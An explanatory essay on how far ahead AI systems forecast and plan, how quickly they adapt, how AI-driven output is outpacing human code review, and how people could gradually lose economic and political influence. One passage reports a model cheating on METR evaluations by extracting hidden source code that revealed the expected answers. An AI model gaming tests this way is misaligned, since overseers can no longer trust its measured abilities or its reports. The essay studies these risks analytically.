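The psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. By this measure, superforecasters see about five times as far ahead. A machine that matches them may therefore already predict events much further ahead than most people can.

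There is little evidence about accuracy over longer spans, even for humans. Philip Tetlock, who, with Mellers, ran the tournaments that identified the superforecasters, had earlier found that political experts' accuracy declined towards chance at about five years. Slow-moving matters are easier to predict. When he and colleagues later checked forecasts of up to 25 years, specialists had done better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Astral Codex Ten calls a study of 25-year forecasts the field's "lone bright spot" on long-range accuracy, and notes that it covers only humans.

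No AI forecaster has existed long enough to take such a test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes of research, it gave a 7 per cent chance and listed plausible obstacles, including the more than 200 viruses that cause colds. If colds do not halve, the forecast will receive an excellent Brier score of 0.0049, but a guess of 7 per cent would score the same. Only many such questions could show whether the system's forecasts for 2040 are better than guesses, and they cannot be scored for another fourteen years.

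Researchers could get results sooner by training a model only on texts from before a certain date, such as 1990, and asking it to forecast the following 25 years. AI forecasting companies already do something similar over shorter periods, by giving their systems snapshots of old data and checking the forecasts against what happened. They can repeat this test as often as they like with an AI, but not with human forecasters, who cannot forget how things turned out. However, some later information may remain in the model and be mistaken for foresight.

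Better machines may also be limited by how predictable the world is. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow until they swamp the forecast. Suppose errors double every two days. Measuring everything a thousand times more precisely would halve the initial error about ten times, which would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. Nobody knows how much of politics or economics works like this. Where it does, a machine could have far better information than people and still forecast only a little further ahead.

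### How long a plan can machines carry out?

The best-known measure of the length of work an AI system can do is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to an AI agent's results:

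$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes an expert time $t$, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is $h$, because the formula gives one half when $t = h$. If $\beta$ is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing tasks a quarter as long as $h$.

In its 2025 paper, METR found that the task-completion time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, the best models had reached the limit of what METR's test could measure. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. It is therefore safest to treat the May figure as a lower bound.

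In November, METR published a new analysis with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which warns that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. The same models still fell short of people on work that depends on judgement. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve less confidence than METR's own tables.

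Cheating makes the measurement even harder. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

Even a perfect measurement of a system's time horizon would not show how far ahead it looks. A 16-hour horizon means that the system has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 16 hours, though it may need only a fraction of that time. It may also complete a long task without planning far ahead. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next problem. An agent could fix each fault as it appears. Conversely, a short task can involve looking decades ahead, as when someone spends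 five minutes buying a thirty-year bond. METR also gives its agents clear instructions and success criteria, so the tests leave out much of the work of choosing goals.

Still, long tasks require an agent to stay on course, as does carrying out a plan over years. If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours after $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ doublings, or about 20 months. But a multi-year plan consists of many tasks. An agent with an even chance of completing each of ten week-long stages would get through all ten about once in a thousand attempts, unless it noticed its failures and tried again. Noticing them takes judgement, and the models reportedly remain weaker at that.

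The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the extrapolation is already wrong. His article *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates of these task lengths based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times higher. Part of the gap exists because METR compares models with skilled people who are new to a project, while the companies' own experts do the same work faster. But Naam also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend in METR's tests predicts.

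The results vary even more outside software. In notes published in January, METR reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. It put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. Machines are improving quickly at long, well-defined computer work, but none of this evidence shows one carrying out a plan as long as those that cities and pension funds routinely follow.

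### Does the most patient party end up owning everything?

Giving more weight to the distant future could matter even if machines forecast and plan no better than people. In 1928 the British mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that a society whose members differ in patience would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980) proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. In his model's only steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

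Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, set out how this works. Each household has a time-preference rate $\rho$, which measures how heavily it discounts benefits for each year of delay. Roughly speaking, it saves while capital earns more than $\rho$ and runs down its savings when capital earns less. Suppose capital earns 5 per cent a year, and two households have rates of 2 and 4 per cent. Both save at first. As capital accumulates, each extra unit earns less, and once the return drops below 4 per cent the less patient household starts to spend its capital. The other keeps saving until the return reaches 2 per cent. In the steady state,

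$$f'(K^*) - \delta = \rho_1$$

where $f'(K^*)$ is the extra output from one more unit of capital, $\delta$ is the rate at which capital wears out, and $\rho_1$ is the time-preference rate of the most patient household. Everyone else discounts the future more heavily than this return would justify, so they hold nothing. However small the difference in patience, the result is the same.

The model also assumes that every household knows all future wages and returns. Impatient households lose their capital even though they foresee the future as well as patient ones do, so better forecasts would not prevent the loss.

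A much less extreme process could still change who has economic power. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and both earn 5 per cent a year. After spending, the first owner's wealth grows by 4 per cent a year and the second's by 2 per cent. After 100 years, their wealth has grown by factors of $1.04^{100} \approx 50.5$ and $1.02^{100} \approx 7.2$, so the first owner has about seven times as much as the second and holds 87 per cent of the total. The second is much richer than at the start but has far less influence over what the economy produces.

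Both arguments depend on property remaining secure for a very long time. With a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything to war, fraud or confiscation, an owner would have only a 37 per cent chance of keeping a fortune for a century. A yearly tax of 2 per cent on the faster-growing fortune alone would also stop it from outgrowing the other, because its growth would fall to about 1.9 per cent, slightly below the other's. But people would need to keep enough political influence to impose the tax, and a very wealthy owner would have the motive and means to oppose it.

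Economists have also found models in which the most patient household does not end up with everything. Mitra and Sorger prove that it does when time runs continuously, but where time moves in steps, other researchers have found economies that cycle or behave chaotically, and one in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, show that when new people keep entering the economy, less patient people can keep some capital indefinitely. History also counts against taking the result literally, since churches and universities have managed endowments for centuries without coming to own everything.

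Machines could take the place of Becker's patient household only if they controlled assets and kept reinvesting them. AI systems generally cannot own property under current law, and when software reinvests a pension fund's returns, the pensioners get richer. Machines could even help impatient people save, as automatic pension contributions do now. The nearer danger is that the people and companies whose machines invest most patiently will accumulate wealth faster than everyone else. Becker's impatient households have only their wages, so if machines owned the capital and human wages fell, people would be worse off than those households.

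### Whose horizon do AI systems serve?

Little suggests that current AI systems care about the distant future for its own sake. The forecast about colds looked ahead to 2040 because a user typed that date. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can now formulate their own questions about the future. That skill is useful, but it doesn't necessarily show that the models care about the answers, since a consultant can raise questions her client had not thought of without caring how they turn out.

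Asking a chatbot whether it prefers $100 today or $110 next year would not settle the matter, because its answer may only repeat what people tend to write. Better evidence would be a system that, without being told to, repeatedly gave up success on its current task to gain something months later. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is some evidence that models pursue aims their users did not set. But the model was trying to score well on its current task, which is a very short-term aim.

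For now, customers mostly decide how far ahead these systems forecast. The same system could look a few days ahead for a trader or as far as 2080 for a city. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, told the same newspaper that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy, because they can act fast on anything that might make money. Governments and medical funders have longer-term interests, and some already use these tools or are considering them.

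People can still choose how much weight to give the future even if machines do all the forecasting and planning. Suppose a town's AI system correctly predicts that a flood barrier costing £20 million today would prevent £100 million of damage in 50 years. If the town discounts future benefits at 2 per cent a year, the barrier is worth about £37 million today and the town should build it. At 5 per cent, it is worth less than £9 million, so the town should not. Residents can choose between those rates without being able to check the flood model, but they need to know that the budget uses a discount rate and be able to change it.

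## How much faster do machines adapt, and where does the human step become the bottleneck?

A town that sets its discount rate at a yearly budget vote can change the rate only once a year, while the AI system that drafts the budget could produce a new version every night. If the system has to wait for the vote, residents keep their say but slow the process, which gives anyone in a hurry a reason to bypass them. That reason gets stronger as people account for more of the total delay.

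### Comparing the clocks

Human genes change extremely slowly. Suppose one person in a hundred carries a gene variant that gives its carriers 5 per cent more surviving children than everyone else, which is a large advantage. In a simple model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5 per cent each generation. Before 99 people in a hundred carry the variant, that ratio must rise from 1/99 to 99, which takes

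$$\frac{\ln(99 \times 99)}{\ln 1.05} \approx 188$$

generations, or about 5,000 years.

A 2026 article in the journal *Science China Information Sciences* contrasts this pace with AI's and calls the difference a mismatch of evolutionary tempo. According to Rambler's *Эволюция человека не успевает за развитием ИИ, считают ученые*, a Russian news report on the article, the human brain reached roughly its present size 300,000 years ago. Nerve signals travel at 1 to 100 metres a second, and neurons fire at most 100 to 200 times a second. Developers, by contrast, can rework an AI model and redeploy it worldwide within weeks.

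The signal speeds are close to the textbook values. The firing limit is too low for some cells, which can fire several hundred times a second, but most neurons fire far less often. A processor that ticks two billion times a second is still ten million times faster than a neuron firing 200 times a second. A computer doesn't necessarily think ten million times faster, though, because the brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once. The AI system that makes a forecast in ten minutes, when human superforecasters take a week, is about a thousand times faster in elapsed time.

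"Within weeks" is plausible for redeploying a model but a little fast for developing a new one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists three leading Claude models that Anthropic released two to three months apart, in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026.

Genetic evolution is also the wrong measure of how fast people adapt, for most purposes. People learned to read, drive and write software without any change in the design of their brains, and if they adapt to AI, they will do it by learning and by changing their institutions. Those changes happen much faster than evolution, though usually still more slowly than new models are released.

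| Change | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| A very useful gene variant spreads through a population | About 5,000 years |
| A British school-leaver becomes a general practitioner | At least 10 years |
| The European Union's AI Act goes from proposal to entry into force | 3 years and 3 months |
| A software company doubles its output per developer with AI | 10 months |
| An AI company releases its next leading model | 2 to 3 months |
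| An operator changes a deployed model's standing instructions | Minutes |

The AI Act shows what can happen when AI develops faster than legislation. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill they were already negotiating.

The software company in the table is the one that He and colleagues studied. Anthropic released all three of those models while the company's developers were still working towards the doubling, and the developers took months to adopt each one. An office can therefore get a new model in a day and still work the same way for a long time.

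### Why software changes faster

When a person learns something, her brain stores it in the connections between its cells, and she can't pass those connections on to anyone else, including her children. Alexei Koulakov, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, estimates that the wiring of the brain's cortex can hold about 280 terabytes, equivalent to 32 years of high-definition video. The human genome can hold about an hour's worth. Genes can pass on some general rules for building a brain, but each person must learn medicine or law from scratch.

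A model's knowledge is stored in files that a developer can copy. For 10,000 doctors to learn about a new treatment, each of them has to study it, whereas the developer of a medical model can teach it once and send out the new version. Copies can also divide up a job. A hundred copies could each test a different design, and the developer could use the results to improve the next version. Software doesn't need to sleep either, so a copy can work 168 hours a week, more than four times as long as a person with a 40-hour job.

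These advantages have drawbacks. An error in the new version reaches every patient at once, while 10,000 doctors would at least make different mistakes. Running many copies is also expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher by AI agent use was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

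People still adapt faster than machines when learning on the job. A lawyer who discovers in March that a judge hates long filings can write a shorter one in April. A deployed model generally keeps the same internal settings until its developer releases a new version, so it can use what the lawyer learned only if someone adds it to the model's instructions or saved notes. That works for a judge's preferences, which fit in a sentence, but it is a poor substitute for years of practice in a particular court.

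### The hour that machines cannot shorten

In 1967 the American computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the remaining parts come to dominate. Suppose a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole job:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

A team might need ten hours to make each change to its product, including one hour for a person to review the result. If machines made the other nine hours of work a hundred times faster, that work would take 0.09 hours and the whole cycle would take 1.09 hours. The team would be about nine times faster, and review would fill 92 per cent of the cycle. Even infinitely fast machines could not make the team more than ten times faster, because the hour of review would remain.

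Before the team used machines, dropping the review would have cut the cycle from ten hours to nine, and few managers would risk a faulty product to save an hour. With machines, dropping it cuts the cycle from 65 minutes to about five. The reviewer is as careful as before and takes no longer, but her review now takes up most of the cycle. In an eight-hour day, the team can make seven changes, while a rival without a reviewer can make nearly 90.

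The manager could also have the reviewer spend six minutes on each change instead of an hour. The cycle would then take 0.19 hours, almost six times as fast as with a full review, and the company could still truthfully tell its customers that a person approves every change.

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps follow one another, but teams can often overlap them by having machines start on the next change while the last one awaits review. The machines would produce about 11 changes an hour, so 11 reviewers could each spend a full hour on one change. The team would then match its rival's output, but it would have to pay 11 reviewers, and each change would still take more than an hour to reach customers. That delay matters very little for an update to a payroll system, but a great deal when the change is needed to stop a cyberattack.

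The pressure to remove people is also weaker when another step is slow. If two of the original nine hours are a physical test that machines can't speed up, the cycle takes 3.07 hours with the review and 2.07 without it, so dropping the review makes the team only about 1.5 times faster. The pressure is therefore strongest in work done entirely on computers, such as writing software.

### What happened to human review

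The company that He and colleagues studied comes close to this example. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers asking them to use AI to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before the company adopts them. The researchers had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

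The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this was due to AI. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate was that AI increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

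Human review could not keep up as the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which people left written comments also fell, from 39 to 21 per cent, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

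Rough arithmetic from these figures suggests that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of close attention to give, and to have handled the extra pull requests by just clicking "approve".

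Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, the human reviews may never have caught much, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss many defects, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. Code review also teaches colleagues how their systems work, so a company could keep its error rate steady while fewer of its people know what to do when something unusual breaks.

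He and colleagues treat the company's results as an upper bound on how much AI can raise output, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. Its review problem may be extreme for the same reasons.

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most of the AI-assisted pull requests it studied closed without any explicit review. Contributors who owned little or none of a project's code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. For changes written without AI, they waited longer than core members. The lighter scrutiny is a concern because outsiders know the code least. But some of the changes may have been trivial, such as spelling corrections, which need little review.

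*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) deals more directly with AI development and covers public code from 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no sign of AI use, a rate that stayed steady from early 2024. For changes with traces of AI, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few very productive people rather than a general habit of accepting AI's work without review. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 per cent, but it had been only about 50 per cent before AI agents were in use, so their work was already reviewed less than other people's.

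*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) makes the much broader claim that information now arrives faster than most people can process, which weakens their ability to judge what is reliable. The reviewers' silent approvals are consistent with this claim, but the reviewers could equally have been sensibly saving effort for the changes that needed it, and comment counts cannot distinguish the two explanations.

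### Where machines still need people

People can be a bottleneck because they choose to check a machine's work or because the machine would fail without their help. The second kind of bottleneck may disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

OpenAI's report has evidence of the second kind. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier sorted the tasks, and the report does not separate interventions that put an agent back on track from those in which the researcher had changed her mind about what she wanted.

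An agent can wait much longer for a human intervention than the intervention itself takes. If an agent gets stuck at six in the evening and its researcher answers at nine the next morning, the work stops for fifteen hours, even if the reply takes only a minute. Researchers deal with this partly by running several agents at once, so that some are working while others wait. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Even if they did nothing but supervise, they could give each hour of an agent's work only about 19 minutes of attention. With ten times as many agents, they could give it less than two minutes.

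In line with Amdahl's law, the report predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. For now these seem to include choosing what to study. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". If so, its staff are still central to the company's research, although agents now work more hours on it than they do.

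The two kinds of bottleneck should therefore develop differently. As agents become more reliable, researchers will need to rescue them less often, and no one will want to keep those interruptions. But a review that exists so people can say no will last only if someone insists on it, and insisting will get harder as everything around it speeds up.

### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most of the delay lies outside the work that AI speeds up. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay, they separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt those products and reorganise around them. Diffusion can take decades even when invention is fast. For example, factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they had redesigned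 their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about forty years.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals, courts and regulators have good reasons to demand evidence first. They also dispute that competition must push people out. A company that gives up control of its AI systems may cause accidents and lose customers, as some self-driving car developers did, while more careful rivals survived. In the ten-hour cycle example, the team without a reviewer makes nearly 90 changes a day, but a single bad change might bankrupt the company. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

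This reply is strongest where the company suffers from its own mistakes and notices them soon, and weaker where other people bear the harm or the damage builds up unseen, as it might in code nobody understands.

Evidence from software supports them on diffusion. According to an article that MIT Sloan published in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Amdahl's law can help interpret this. If coding became 2.8 times faster and everything else took as long as before, a 30 per cent rise in releases would imply that coding had been about 36 per cent of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent. The calculation is crude, since writing more code is not the same as writing it faster,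 but it shows how soon the other steps limit output. If nobody downloads the extra software, the final bottleneck is users' attention.

Adoption by American businesses has also been gradual. On the same US Census Bureau question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. Adoption could speed up, because new technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster. But the 22 per cent overstates how much has changed, because a firm can count as using AI if it only drafts a few emails with it.

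### A century in a decade?

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse reach a very different conclusion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from 2025. They argue that AI could soon drive a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the research effort AI systems could supply has been growing about 25-fold a year. Once AI contributes about as much as human researchers, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has, and they think this would more than make up for new discoveries becoming harder to make.

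In such a decade, each year would bring ten years of change. A student who entered medical school at the start would qualify as a general practitioner after a century of medical advances. A law that took three years to pass would arrive after thirty years of developments. Governments had thirteen days to avoid a nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and an equivalent crisis might leave 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new weapons, new routes to dictatorship and other hard problems to arrive in quick succession. Some decisions about them would be hard to reverse, and some might have to be made before more capable AI could help.

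By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the steps that machines can't speed up take no more than a tenth of the time today. Drug trials, construction and staff training surely take more than that in most fields. On this reasoning, the whole economy looks unlikely to go through a century of change in ten years unless robots and much better simulations also shorten the physical steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse could reply that a massive research effort would change the steps themselves. A laboratory that would have tested ten drugs one after another could test them all at once, or work out in advance which nine would fail.

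The software figures are evidence against a tenfold speed-up so far, but they describe tools used under close human direction. We can't infer from them what would happen if AI systems did most of the research themselves, which OpenAI hopes to achieve by March 2028. The evidence on adoption has limited relevance, because a few AI companies can change rapidly while most firms barely use their products. That would make democratic control harder, because voters and legislators would see little change in their own workplaces and so might feel no urgency about systems advancing quickly elsewhere.

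Institutions can move faster when they have to. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, a bill of more than 300 pages, six days after ministers introduced it. The House of Commons approved it in a single day without a formal vote. Governments could also try to slow AI down.

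## Why would falling behind cost people their influence?

Whether a government tries to slow AI down will depend partly on whom it needs. Governments listen to citizens because citizens can vote them out, and because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff hospitals and serve in the army. AI could weaken the second reason by doing more of that work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that citizens' votes would then lose influence too, and that people could lose influence over the economy and culture in much the same way. This could happen simply because companies, ministries and households kept choosing whichever worker was cheaper or better, even if no machine rebelled and nobody wanted the result.

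### The argument step by step

The paper makes six main claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side through explicit acts, such as voting and buying, and also because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
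4. Where a system already rewards something that harms people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people lose the power to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps for good, and may struggle even to stay alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A hospital that treats its nurses badly enough will run out of nurses, and nurses may refuse an order they think is cruel. Neither protection needs a law or a vote. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of support is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to do without it.

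Explicit influence also depends on people being needed, so the third claim covers both kinds. Shoppers can punish a company by buying from its rival, but most of them earn their money by working. Voters can elect a new government, but that government needs officials and police officers to carry out its decisions.

As for the fourth claim, a company whose app earns money for each minute of attention already has a reason to keep users awake at night, and a better model of each user would help it do so. Better foresight and faster adaptation would also let AI take over more kinds of work. The argument only requires AI to be good enough at that work and cheaper than people, not better than them at everything.

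### Can people keep their jobs and still be unable to live on them?

Wages make up more than half of all income in most rich countries, so companies mostly make what workers want to buy. If that money went to the owners of machines instead, companies would make what those owners wanted, and builders might put up more data centres and fewer houses.

Economists have an old reason to doubt that machines would take all the jobs. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The same reasoning, known as comparative advantage, applies to people and machines. Suppose each can write reports or inspect buildings:

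| | Reports per hour | Inspections per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The machine is better at both inspecting buildings and writing reports. But it could write five reports in the time it takes to do one inspection, while a person could write only half a report in the time she takes to do one. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense for machines to write the reports and people to inspect the buildings. If machine time costs £200 an hour, a machine's inspection costs £10 and its report costs £2. A person who charges £10 an inspection earns £20 an hour, ten times what she would earn by writing reports.

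She cannot charge more than that, because her customers would switch to a machine. In general,

$$w \le \frac{r}{k}$$

where $w$ is her hourly wage, $r$ is the cost of an hour of machine time, and $k$ is the number of hours of her work that a machine does in that hour, which is 10 for inspections. If $r$ falls to £20, her wage can be no more than £2.

An hour's wage still buys her ten reports, because a report now costs only 20p. But some things don't get cheaper along with machine time. Suppose food and a room cost £40 a day. She used to earn £160 in eight hours, and now she earns £16. She still has a job and a comparative advantage in inspections, but she can't live on her pay.

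Cheap machines should also make food cheaper, since they can drive tractors and stack shelves. But food still needs land, water and energy, and owners of data centres may want the same land and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on how such competition could make necessities unaffordable for workers. David Duvenaud, one of those colleagues, also linked unemployment to competition for resources in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin.

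Something like this happened to working horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still work, but most no longer earned enough to cover their feed and stabling. The comparison has limits because people, unlike horses, can own property and vote for pensions.

Wages could also stay high if people kept finding valuable new uses for machine time, because that would keep both $r$ and the limit on wages high. Kulveit and colleagues include a graph in which wages first rise and later collapse, so a long period of rising pay would not refute their argument, and it would make the danger harder to notice.

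The economist Pascual Restrepo takes the reasoning to its limit in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work and that computing capacity keeps growing. Machines then take over every task that would otherwise hold back growth, though people may keep some of the less essential ones. Wages settle at the value of the computing capacity needed to replace a worker, as in the inspection example. They need not be low, and could be higher than today's. But labour's share of total income falls towards zero. In a simplified version,

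$$\text{labour's share} = \frac{H}{H + Q}$$

where $Q$ is the capacity of all the machines and $H$ is the capacity it would take to replace all human work. If the two are equal, workers receive half of all income. If machine capacity then doubles every year for ten years, they receive about 0.1 per cent, even if nobody's pay has fallen by a penny. Output would barely change if everyone stopped working, hence the title.

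Restrepo's result is a clear case of relative disempowerment. Workers could be richer than ever, but a strike would barely reduce output, and their spending would be too small to affect what most companies make. For the inspector who earns £16 a day, the loss is absolute unless she has another income, which might come from shares in the machines or from the state. In a much larger economy, feeding everyone would take only a tiny share of output, but someone would have to choose to pay for it.

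### What would a state still need from its citizens?

The state can tax the owners of machines and pay everyone else. Pensioners already live partly on state payments and still have influence, but the state that pays them depends on workers who expect to be pensioners one day.

Kulveit and colleagues think a state would have less reason to please its citizens if AI supplied its revenue, its officials and its security forces. They compare such a state with rentier states, which live off oil or other natural resources and have less need to bargain with taxpayers. A government that gets most of its money from a few AI companies might pay more attention to those companies than to voters.

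Soldiers and officials can also refuse to obey. In August 1991, a coup by hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Automated forces would presumably do whatever their controllers had built them to do. They might refuse an illegal order, but only if someone had designed them to and nobody had since changed the design.

Norway is a counterexample. It was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one while putting much of the money into a public fund. This suggests that a state can become rich from something other than its citizens' work without turning against them, if it has strong institutions first. But Norwegians still staff the country's schools, courts and army. Oil replaced some of their taxes but almost none of their labour, so no country has yet tested the full argument.

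People could lose their influence under a machine-run state even if it wasn't cruel. It could approve planning applications in a minute and rarely make a mistake, and citizens might like it better than the state they have now. But if they later wanted something it did not recommend, they would be in the same position as the townspeople who reject a budget and only get the same one back in new words.

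### Can a culture stop serving the people in it?

Until recently, every song, creed and political idea needed people to spread it, so ideas that badly harmed their followers tended to die out or stay small. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have almost none today. This filter is weak, since plenty of harmful customs, such as smoking, have survived. But a culture that left people unable to work or raise children could not last.

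AI systems can write, recommend and respond to cultural works themselves, so an idea could spread because machines pass it on, whether or not it benefits people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, disputes much of the paper's argument but calls it "a great point" that culture has had to keep people economically productive, and that this limit would disappear once their work was no longer needed.

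People could start to lose influence through things they enjoy. Someone might prefer an AI companion that never gets bored to a friend who does, and a news summary that flatters her to one that doesn't. Her tastes still have an effect, because the companion adapts to them. But if the companion also changes her tastes, it becomes hard to tell whether she likes what the culture supplies because it suits her or because it has shaped what she likes.

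### How does one loss lead to another?

People can often use one system to correct another. Voters can make a state break up a monopoly, and newspapers can shame a state into behaving better. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time.

Suppose a data centre comes to supply 70 per cent of a town's revenue, and residents' taxes the rest. When the owner asks for cheaper electricity, the council finds it hard to refuse. Other customers' bills rise, driving out a bakery and a garage, and the town becomes more dependent on the data centre. The owner sponsors the local news service, whose AI writers cover the jobs fair more often than the electricity bills. At the next election, fewer residents think the council could have changed electricity prices. Nobody has broken the law or taken away a vote, and residents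 could still reverse any one of these steps, but each makes the others harder to reverse.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how people could lose influence inside a government once AI matches them at nearly all kinds of work. "Policy myopia" is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slower dangers. AI systems that promote whatever gets attention would make it worse, and officials would feel pressure to respond to each crisis immediately. Human deliberation would start to seem too slow, much as an hour of human review does when machines speed up everything around it. The government would cut back on deliberation, its experts would leave or lose their skills, and it would then have more reason to delegate the next decision to AI.

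Sahoo puts this into an equation:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t)$$

Here $C_t$ is the human ability to challenge and change what AI recommends in year $t$, and $D_t$ is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. $U_t$ is 1 if people don't use their ability that year and 0 if they do. Sahoo sets $\delta$ at 0.08 and $\alpha$ at 0.09. A government that delegates everything and never practises loses 17 per cent of its remaining ability each year and has about 16 per cent left after ten years. As $C$ falls, $D$ rises, which speeds up the loss. In the simulation, recovery becomes impractical after 15 to 20 years.

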